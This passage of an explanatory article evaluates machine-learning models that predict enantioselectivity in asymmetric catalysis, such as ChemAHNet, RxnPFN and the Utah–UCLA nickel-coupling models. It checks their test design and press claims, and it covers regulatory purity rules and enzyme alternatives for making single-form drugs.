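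Accuracy dropped when the developers removed any one of the three. The network's input is text that lists the atoms and bonds of the starting material, solvent and catalyst. Cheng also writes that the network learns from molecular geometries and electronic structures, but it receives no computed shapes or charges and can learn their effects only from patterns in the results.

The third module predicts an "interaction mode", meaning which way round the double bond sits against the metal. The obvious alternative was to predict the R or S label that chemists give each handed carbon. They assign it by ranking the four attached groups, mainly by atomic number, and checking whether the top three run clockwise or anticlockwise.

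A small change far from the reacting carbon can alter the ranking. On a carbon that carries a hydrogen, a methyl group, a benzene ring and a CH₂OH group, the CH₂OH outranks the benzene ring because of its oxygen. Replacing the CH₂OH with CH₂CH₃ puts the benzene ring first and flips the label, even though the groups point the same way as before. A network trained on R and S labels would have to learn these naming rules as well as the chemistry.

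Labels are even more awkward when both carbons of the double bond become handed. There are four possible combinations of R and S, but hydrogen normally adds to both carbons from the same side, so a given starting material has only two main outcomes, one for each face that can point towards the metal.

### What the 88.9% means

ChemAHNet identified the dominant form correctly in 88.9% of cases, more than any model its developers compared it with. It predicted the size of the energy gap less accurately. Xie and colleagues quote its published R² as 0.591 and its root-mean-square error as 1.27 kcal/mol.

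That error can't fairly be compared with the much smaller Utah–UCLA figures. The hydrogenation gaps carry a sign for the favoured form, and the published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 2 kcal/mol, roughly five times that of the nickel data. Predicting the wrong form also produces large errors. If a reaction gives 90% e.e. and the network predicts 90% e.e. in favour of the opposite form, the error is 3.5 kcal/mol. If just 5% of the predictions were wrong in this way, they would account for more than a third of the mean squared error.

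A bigger concern is how familiar the test reactions were. The split assigned individual reactions to training or testing, and chemists often run the same starting material with many catalysts. Xie and colleagues counted the overlaps among the 940 test reactions:

| Also present in a reaction outside the test set | Test reactions |
|---|---|
| Same starting material | 814 |
| Same starting material and product | 717 |
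| Same starting material and ligand | 354 |
| All eight recorded fields the same | 151 |

For 98 of the 151 repeats, at least one of the matching records also had the same e.e. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model can choose a catalyst for a starting material that chemists have already hydrogenated. This is useful but much easier than predicting an unfamiliar reaction.

Xie's team also retrained ChemAHNet from its released code and got an R² of only 0.492. They trained it on somewhat fewer reactions and used separate validation data to choose the final version of the network. The original trained network was not available, so it is unclear why the scores differ.

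An ensemble of decision trees, a much simpler model, came close to the published score, reaching about 0.56 when given the starting material, catalyst and conditions but not the product. RxnPFN, the method Xie and colleagues propose, reached 0.729. It uses a network already trained to fill in missing values in artificial tables of numbers. The known reactions form the rows of a table, the new reaction is a row with its result missing, and the network fills in that result without any change to its weights. RxnPFN's score rises to 0.805 when the product is included, but the product's recorded handedness largely gives away the answer, and ChemAHNet was not given that information.

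### Moving to other reactions

Cheng presents a test on a second reaction as evidence that ChemAHNet works on other reactions. In this one, a chiral phosphoric acid catalyzes the addition of sulfur compounds called thiols to imines. Hoque, Jain and colleagues (2026), who tested their own network on the same data, report in *Machine learning models for catalytic asymmetric reactions of simple alkenes* that that test gave an R² of 0.918 and a root-mean-square error of 0.209 kcal/mol.

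These scores are excellent, but ChemAHNet appears to have trained on about 80% of the 1,075 thiol reactions before predicting the rest. The test therefore shows that the design works for another reaction once chemists have plenty of results for it, not that knowledge of hydrogenation helps with thiols. The data also cover every combination of 43 catalysts and 25 pairs of reaction partners, so a random split leaves almost every catalyst and pair in the training set. Two other networks did about as well.

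Xie and colleagues ran harder tests on a pool of 15,226 hydrogenations, ketone reductions and oxidations. They removed whole groups of reactions from the known data and predicted the missing group:

| Absent from the known data | R², RxnPFN | R², decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Ligand family | 0.611 | 0.558 |
| Publication (hydrogenations) | 0.498 | 0.430 |
| Skeleton of the starting material | 0.460 | 0.405 |

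On the original split, the scores were 0.856 and 0.814. Even the lower figures make the models look better than they are, because the models were given the recorded products and because guessing each reaction type's average scores about 0.27 on the original test set. A model trained on thousands of reactions evidently still needs close precedents.

### When the published data are few and mostly good

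Most reactions have far fewer than 9,478 results. Hoque and colleagues collected 376 published reactions in which copper or palladium catalysts convert alkenes into three-membered rings or attach a flat ring to them. Many of the ligands are BOX or PyOx, as in the nickel work. The reactions cover about 0.5% of the possible combinations of alkene, ligand and partner.

The results also include relatively few low values, and the average is 76% e.e. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that published work probably over-represents successes. Chemists have little reason to write up a ligand that gave 10% e.e., so a model has few examples of poor ligands to learn from. A model that predicted high selectivity for everything would be right most of the time but wouldn't help chemists choose a ligand.

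Their remedy changes how much each training error counts. The network represents each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, and training normally minimises the squared difference between predicted and measured e.e. The modified version halves this penalty for reactions with an e.e. above a chosen boundary. An error of 10 percentage points then gives a penalty of 100 for a reaction with 20% e.e. but only 50 for one with 90%, so training gives more weight to errors on poor ligands.

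Reweighting reduced the root-mean-square error only slightly, from 10.6 to 9.8 percentage points of e.e. over 30 random splits. The best boundary was 30% e.e., but the researchers seem to have chosen it by its test error, which makes the improvement look slightly larger than it is. A plain network using molecular fingerprints (lists of the fragments present in each molecule) had an error of 9.6 without reweighting. Hoque and colleagues preferred the graph network because the gap between its training and test errors was smaller, but the test error matters more to a chemist who wants accurate predictions.

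Their controls are more informative. When they shuffled the e.e. values among the reactions, the error rose to 25.2 points, about the same as for a model that had learned nothing. When they replaced each ingredient's structure with a simple label, the error was 14.4, compared with about 22 for always guessing the average. Labels alone therefore captured over half of the variation, as in the 2018 dispute, and the structures added a good deal more. On molecules with unfamiliar skeletons, the reweighted network's error rose to 13.9.

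Reweighting makes the recorded failures count for more, but if nobody published results for an entire type of poor ligand, the model still has no examples of it. Complete ligand screens, including the bad results, would help more. The 29-ligand screen in the styrene oxide work is valuable because Lau and colleagues reported all of it.

Another way to cope with scarce data is to train a network first on molecules that have no reaction results. In *Molecular Machine Learning Approach to Enantioselective C–H Bond Activation Reactions*, Hoque, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the next character in text strings representing about a million molecules, then trained it further on a small set of palladium reactions. The first stage required no extra experiments and modestly reduced the average test error, from 9.0 to 7.8 points of e.e. The error also varied less between splits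 of the data.

In *A meta-learning approach for selectivity prediction in asymmetric catalysis*, Singh and Hernández-Lobato (2025) instead trained a model on many small prediction tasks drawn from published hydrogenations, so that it could adapt to a new set of reactions from a few examples. One test used 64 examples, which is more than the whole styrene oxide dataset contains.

### A direct comparison on the nickel data

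Xie and colleagues tried several of these methods on the nine new styrene oxide combinations that Gallarati and colleagues had measured. Each method used the same 52 results. The right-hand column gives the errors when a method predicted only the difference from a reaction already measured, the one with L6 and the same product.

| Method | Mean absolute error (kcal/mol) | Error relative to L6 (kcal/mol) |
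|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on reactions | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Graph network | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| RxnPFN | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Utah–UCLA, linear | 0.16 | – |
| Utah–UCLA, SISSO | 0.11 | – |
| Simple addition, no model | – | 0.10 |

The middle column is strong evidence for transition-state descriptors when data are scarce. The last row, an additive estimate, is less favorable to them. Like the older equations, it keeps the difference between two ligands fixed, so a ligand 0.40 kcal/mol worse than L6 on the model product should also be 0.40 kcal/mol worse on product 23. This estimate did about as well as SISSO and better than the linear model. Ligand and partner effects were apparently additive in these nine reactions, so the test could not show much benefit from describing the two together.

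Nine reactions are too few to rank the best methods, and Xie's team thought of using L6 as a reference only after seeing the direct errors. The additive estimate needs a result for the ligand on the model product, so it could not have suggested L66, which nobody had tried on that product. Using references made RxnPFN's predictions worse on the pooled nickel couplings, where most of the test reactions had no comparable measurement.

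### Where each approach works best

| | Utah–UCLA | ChemAHNet | Hoque and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 38 to about 250 | about 8,500 | about 260 |
| Prediction | energy gap | energy gap and dominant form | e.e. |
| Quantum chemistry | up to two weeks for 195 ligands | none | none |
| Least familiar test | related reaction, mostly new ligand classes | thiol addition, after training on it | new molecular skeletons |
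| New laboratory tests | about 50 reactions | none reported | none |

Deep learning is most attractive for a well-studied reaction. A chemist can enter the structures without knowing the mechanism and quickly compare thousands of catalysts. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, training a graph network on the pooled reactions took about 44 minutes, and RxnPFN made 1,501 predictions in about 12 seconds after three minutes of preparation. In 82 groups of test reactions that differed only in the catalyst, RxnPFN ranked the best catalyst first 68% of the time, compared with 26% for random choice. The decision trees did so 66% of the time, which means much of the benefit comes from having the data.

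The Utah–UCLA approach has the advantage when a coupling is new but its likely mechanism is familiar. Its model predicted reaction H fairly well without any results for it. RxnPFN failed a similar test on palladium-catalysed Heck reactions. For papers absent from its table, RxnPFN's average error was 18.1 points on the reported selectivity scale, compared with 10.8 from guessing the other papers' average. Adding four results from the new paper cut the error to 5.9. The two tests may not be equally hard, because the Heck papers may differ from one another more than the nickel couplings do. Still, RxnPFN needed a few experiments on the new reaction even though it had hundreds of precedents.

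The two studies differ most clearly in laboratory testing. Gallarati and colleagues ran reactions chosen using their models and reported both good and disappointing results. Hoque and colleagues used their 2026 network to screen 35 BOX ligands for a step towards the painkiller naproxen, but did not test the suggested ligands in the laboratory. Some predictions exceeded 99% e.e., and the network's final step does not prevent impossible values above 100%. Predicting an energy gap avoids this problem, since any gap converts to an e.e. below 100%. The 2025 palladium project, which also used deep learning, did include laboratory tests of ligands that its network had generated.

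Combining the approaches can also improve predictions. For another nickel coupling, Xie and colleagues averaged RxnPFN's predictions with those of a model that other chemists had built specifically to transfer knowledge from palladium. The averaged predictions had an R² of 0.71, compared with 0.59 and 0.63 for the separate models, though the test included only 21 predictions.

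## What the results mean for making medicines

The University of Utah presented the study as news about drug discovery. Lisa Potter wrote the press release, UCLA reprinted it as *AI tool predicts drug-building reactions, speeding discovery*, and the trade publication Drug Target Review ran a news report that closely followed it. This coverage quotes only the study's own authors. Several of its claims are fair, but some of the most striking ones misapply numbers from the paper.

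### The press claims beside the paper

The release's subtitle describes the system as "cutting months of lab work to days". Gallarati and colleagues use a similar phrase for the computing time they saved by optimising structures with xTB instead of DFT. The paper doesn't compare laboratory time or costs with and without the system. In the acetal search, the calculations took about two weeks before the program could suggest a ligand. Bucci's estimate in the release, "potentially saving weeks or months", is easier to defend because it refers to reactions a chemist no longer has to run. Drug Target Review left out the subtitle but wrote that the system was designed to speed up the work "dramatically", a word Potter did not use.

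Potter also describes a filter that can screen tens of thousands of chemical structures. The largest job in the paper involved about 70,000 structures, which were different shapes of the nickel complexes formed by 195 ligands, or about 360 shapes per ligand. The chemists were therefore choosing among 195 ligands, not tens of thousands of candidate catalysts or drugs. At the same pace and on the same computers, modelling 10,000 ligands would take about two years.

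According to the release, results from four papers were the only training data. That is true of the model for reactions D to G, but the researchers built others:

| Model | Published sources | Results used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Styrene oxide coupling | one paper | 52 |
| Reactions A–C | three papers | 38 |
| Reactions D–G | four papers | 46 |
| Reaction I | various nickel couplings | about 250, then Bucci's new results |

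Even 250 results is very little for machine learning, so Potter's broader point about sparse data stands. Potter also counts past work by Doyle and Sigman among the four papers, but two of the papers behind reactions D to G came from Reisman's group and a third from Cristina Nevado and co-workers. Potter may have been thinking of the styrene oxide paper, from Doyle's laboratory, or the 2017 paper by Doyle, Sigman and others that supplied the manganese procedure for the new tests in reaction D.

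Bucci is quoted as running 5–10 reactions where 50–60 were once needed. The larger figure is close to the 56 experiments that the styrene oxide model made unnecessary, but none of the paper's case studies used as few as 5–10. For products 16 and 23, the researchers used the model to screen 44 alternatives to L6, or 88 combinations, and the main article reports results for 12 of those combinations. In the acetal search, they tested 26 of 195 ligands. Both fractions are about one in seven, which is consistent with Bucci's ratio but not with the exact numbers.

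That ratio leaves out the experiments that produced the training data. The styrene oxide model needed 52 results before it could reduce the number of reactions chemists had to run, and building it took little effort only because Lau and colleagues had already run those experiments.

The release also says the model "reliably" forecasts how the components behave, which overstates its performance. Two of the three ligands it recommended for product 23 were slightly worse than the existing one. Potter's example of a good asymmetric reaction gives a 95:5 mixture. Among the new results that the main article lists individually, only L66 in reaction D reached that level, and the model had predicted about 89:11 for it.

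Doyle's remark that the workflow is "not a black box" is fair for the linear equations, which a chemist can read term by term. It fits the Gaussian process less well, since the researchers needed SHAP to interpret it. Gallarati and colleagues also acknowledge that the large number of descriptors makes it hard to identify the most important ones. The claim that the workflow can apply across fields is a prediction, because every test used nickel couplings.

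### Where a chemist would use it

The system helps chemists choose a ligand for one step in the synthesis of a molecule they have already decided to make. It can't help with drug discovery in the narrow sense of finding a molecule that treats a disease, because it contains no information about what a molecule does in the body.

In UCLA's version of the release, Sigman gives the more specific example of a company that needs large quantities of a compound for a clinical trial and wants to use a published reaction that nobody has tried on that compound. Early in a project, chemists need only small samples and may want to test both mirror-image forms, so making a 50:50 mixture and separating it can be good enough. Larger trials need much more of the chosen form, and half of every 50:50 batch would be waste, so a selective catalyst becomes worth looking for.

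The styrene oxide work is the closest the study comes to this situation. A company's chemists would use their own coupling partners in the published reaction, model the three nickel structures for each available ligand, rank the ligands with equations trained on the published results, and then test the top few. Modelling 16 ligands would take about a day at the pace of the acetal work.

The system is most valuable when ligands are hard to get. A chemist could buy about 92 of the 195 ligands in the acetal search. These would fit on a standard 96-well plate, which chemists use to run many small reactions at once, and a company with the right equipment might test them all. The other 103 would have to be made. If each took a week, one chemist would need about two years, whereas the pipeline modelled the whole set in two weeks.

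A wrong recommendation also costs more when the ligand isn't readily available. The paper's supplementary material includes characterisation data for L144, which suggests the researchers had to make it. For product 23, L144 performed slightly worse than L6.

Nobody has shown that the system helps to make a drug. The styrene oxide products share a two-ring pattern with some medicines, but drug candidates often carry additional groups that can bind nickel or react in unwanted ways. The models also leave out yield, which can matter more than selectivity. A ligand that gives 90% e.e. in 10% yield turns only 9.5% of the starting material into the desired form, while one that gives 74% e.e. in 80% yield turns about 70% into that form.

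Scaling up brings problems that the models don't cover, such as removing heat and, for light-driven couplings, getting enough light into a large vessel. Concentration may matter too. Drug discovery expert Per Arvidsson, who worked on asymmetric catalysis as a doctoral student, recalls in SciLifeLab's *On the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and its implications on drug discovery* (2026) that metal catalysts can form larger complexes and aggregates in solution than a drawing of the reaction suggests. The pipeline models a single nickel atom with a single ligand, so it would miss such effects.

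Still, Bucci did test the predictions, which counts in the study's favour. Jensen (2026), in *Modeling Reaction Feasibility to Identify New Opportunities for Sigmatropic Rearrangements*, complains that chemists rarely test computed predictions in new experiments. Jensen was praising a project in which Jordan Liles and colleagues used computed energy barriers to look for new ways of making natural products. Their search produced 23 promising candidates, and they then made one, norbrachycoumarin, which chemists had first isolated in 1986 but never synthesised. A similar demonstration with a drug candidate would greatly strengthen the case for the Utah–UCLA system.

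### What regulators ask about purity

The FDA sets no minimum e.e. in its 1992 policy on mirror-image drugs. The policy still has final status and is not on the FDA's list of withdrawn and expired guidances. The FDA expects a company to know how much of each form was present in the material it used for laboratory, animal and human studies. The application should include a test that can distinguish the forms in both the drug substance and the finished product. The company should also check whether one form turns into the other during storage, though it may not need to keep checking once it has shown that this doesn't happen.

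Companies must also set limits for each form. The material in a clinical trial should contain no more impurity than the material in the earlier toxicity studies. If a company did its toxicity studies with a batch of 98% e.e., which contains 1% of the unwanted form, the larger batch for the next trial in Sigman's example could contain at most 1%.

A reaction at 25 °C needs an energy gap of about 2.72 kcal/mol to reach 98% e.e. without further purification. L66 gave 1.47 kcal/mol for product 23, and L116 gave 0.98 in reaction I. At those selectivities, a company would have to purify the product or greatly improve the reaction.

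A company without a good catalyst can develop the 50:50 mixture first and switch to a single form later. The FDA then accepts a shortened set of studies on the single form. These usually include a repeat-dose toxicity study of up to three months and a reproductive toxicity study, both with the mixture tested for comparison. Finding a selective ligand early could spare a company these extra studies.

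When Health Canada's *Guidance for Industry* was open for comment, some respondents objected to using assays that distinguish the two forms throughout development. They proposed an ordinary assay plus a separate check for the opposite form as an impurity. Health Canada replied that form-specific assays would be necessary in certain situations. An accurate prediction of e.e. would not replace any of these measurements.

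### Other ways to obtain one form

According to Arvidsson, chemists make most single-form drugs by asymmetric catalysis. They also have several alternatives, the most direct of which is to make both forms and separate them. By 1992, the FDA regarded large-scale separation as a commercial option alongside asymmetric synthesis.

The disadvantage is the waste. The following table shows how much product a chemist would need to obtain 1 kg of the pure desired form, assuming a perfect separation with no losses:

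| Starting mixture | Desired form | Amount needed for 1 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 mixture | 50% | 2.00 kg |
| Reaction I with L116 (68% e.e.) | 84% | 1.19 kg |
| Product 23 with L6 (74% e.e.) | 87% | 1.15 kg |
| Product 23 with L66 (85% e.e.) | 92.5% | 1.08 kg |

Even the modest selectivity in reaction I would save 0.81 kg of material compared with a 50:50 mixture. Switching from L6 to L66 would save only another 0.07 kg, which alone might not justify a long search for a ligand. But the purer mixture may also be easier to purify, which could be worth more than the material saved.

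In kinetic resolution, a related method, a one-handed catalyst reacts faster with one mirror-image form in a mixture and leaves most of the other behind. At least half the material is still the wrong form and is wasted unless chemists can convert and reuse it. The nickel couplings avoid this loss because they use both forms of the starting material.

Chemists can also start from a one-handed natural substance, such as an amino acid or a sugar. The starting material then provides the handedness, so they don't need to search for a ligand. This works well if the drug's structure resembles a natural substance, but nature often makes only one of the two forms in quantity.

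Enzymes are probably the strongest competitor to metal catalysts for some drug ingredients, especially chiral amines, in which the handed carbon is attached to nitrogen. According to *Expanding the repertoire of imine reductases by mining divergent biosynthetic pathways*, ordinary chemical routes to these amines often give 50:50 mixtures or insufficient purity, followed by a tedious separation. *AlphaFold-Guided Semi-Rational Engineering of an (R)-Amine Transaminase for Green Synthesis* adds harsh conditions and expensive noble metals to the drawbacks. Both papers come from researchers who develop enzymes, and the objection to noble metals doesn't apply to nickel itself.

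Enzymes called imine reductases can join an amine to a ketone or aldehyde and set the product's handedness at the same time. They have also been scaled up from milligram experiments to reactions that make tons of product, according to Gilio, Thorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Reductive aminations by imine reductases*. Finding an enzyme that works on a particular starting material remains difficult, as does finding a ligand for a new coupling partner.

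*Neue Enzyme als Bio-Katalysatoren für Pharmaindustrie entdeckt*, a German-language news item from the University of Graz, reports that Jörg Schrittwieser's team identified many new enzymes suited to making chiral amines. The team then used its laboratory results and machine learning to greatly speed up the search for enzymes that work on other starting materials.

Researchers at the drug company AbbVie and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a similar approach to transaminases, enzymes that replace the oxygen of a ketone with an amino group. In *A machine learning-based workflow for transaminase selection*, Rago, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) ran 336 reactions and trained models to predict both selectivity and how much starting material the enzyme converts. The models beat the baselines, and the researchers used them to choose enzymes for a set of cyclic ketones kept out of training.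 The project needed several times as much data as the styrene oxide model, but its models also predict activity, which the nickel models can't do.

Enzymes and nickel catalysts are only partial substitutes for each other. The amine-making enzymes set the handedness while attaching nitrogen to a carbon, and the nickel couplings set it while joining two carbons. The best choice depends on which bond a chemist needs to make, and a company might use both in different steps of the same synthesis.

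### Use since publication

Other chemists have started to reuse the study's data. For example, Xie and colleagues used it to evaluate RxnPFN, though that is different from using the Utah–UCLA pipeline to develop a reaction.

Neither Potter nor Drug Target Review names a company that uses the system, and Sigman describes the benefits to industry as a future possibility. A company that already works with these couplings could try it fairly easily. The code is public, so the company's chemists could run the calculations on their own computers without revealing the structures of confidential compounds. They could also add unpublished results to the training data, including failures, which rarely appear in journals.
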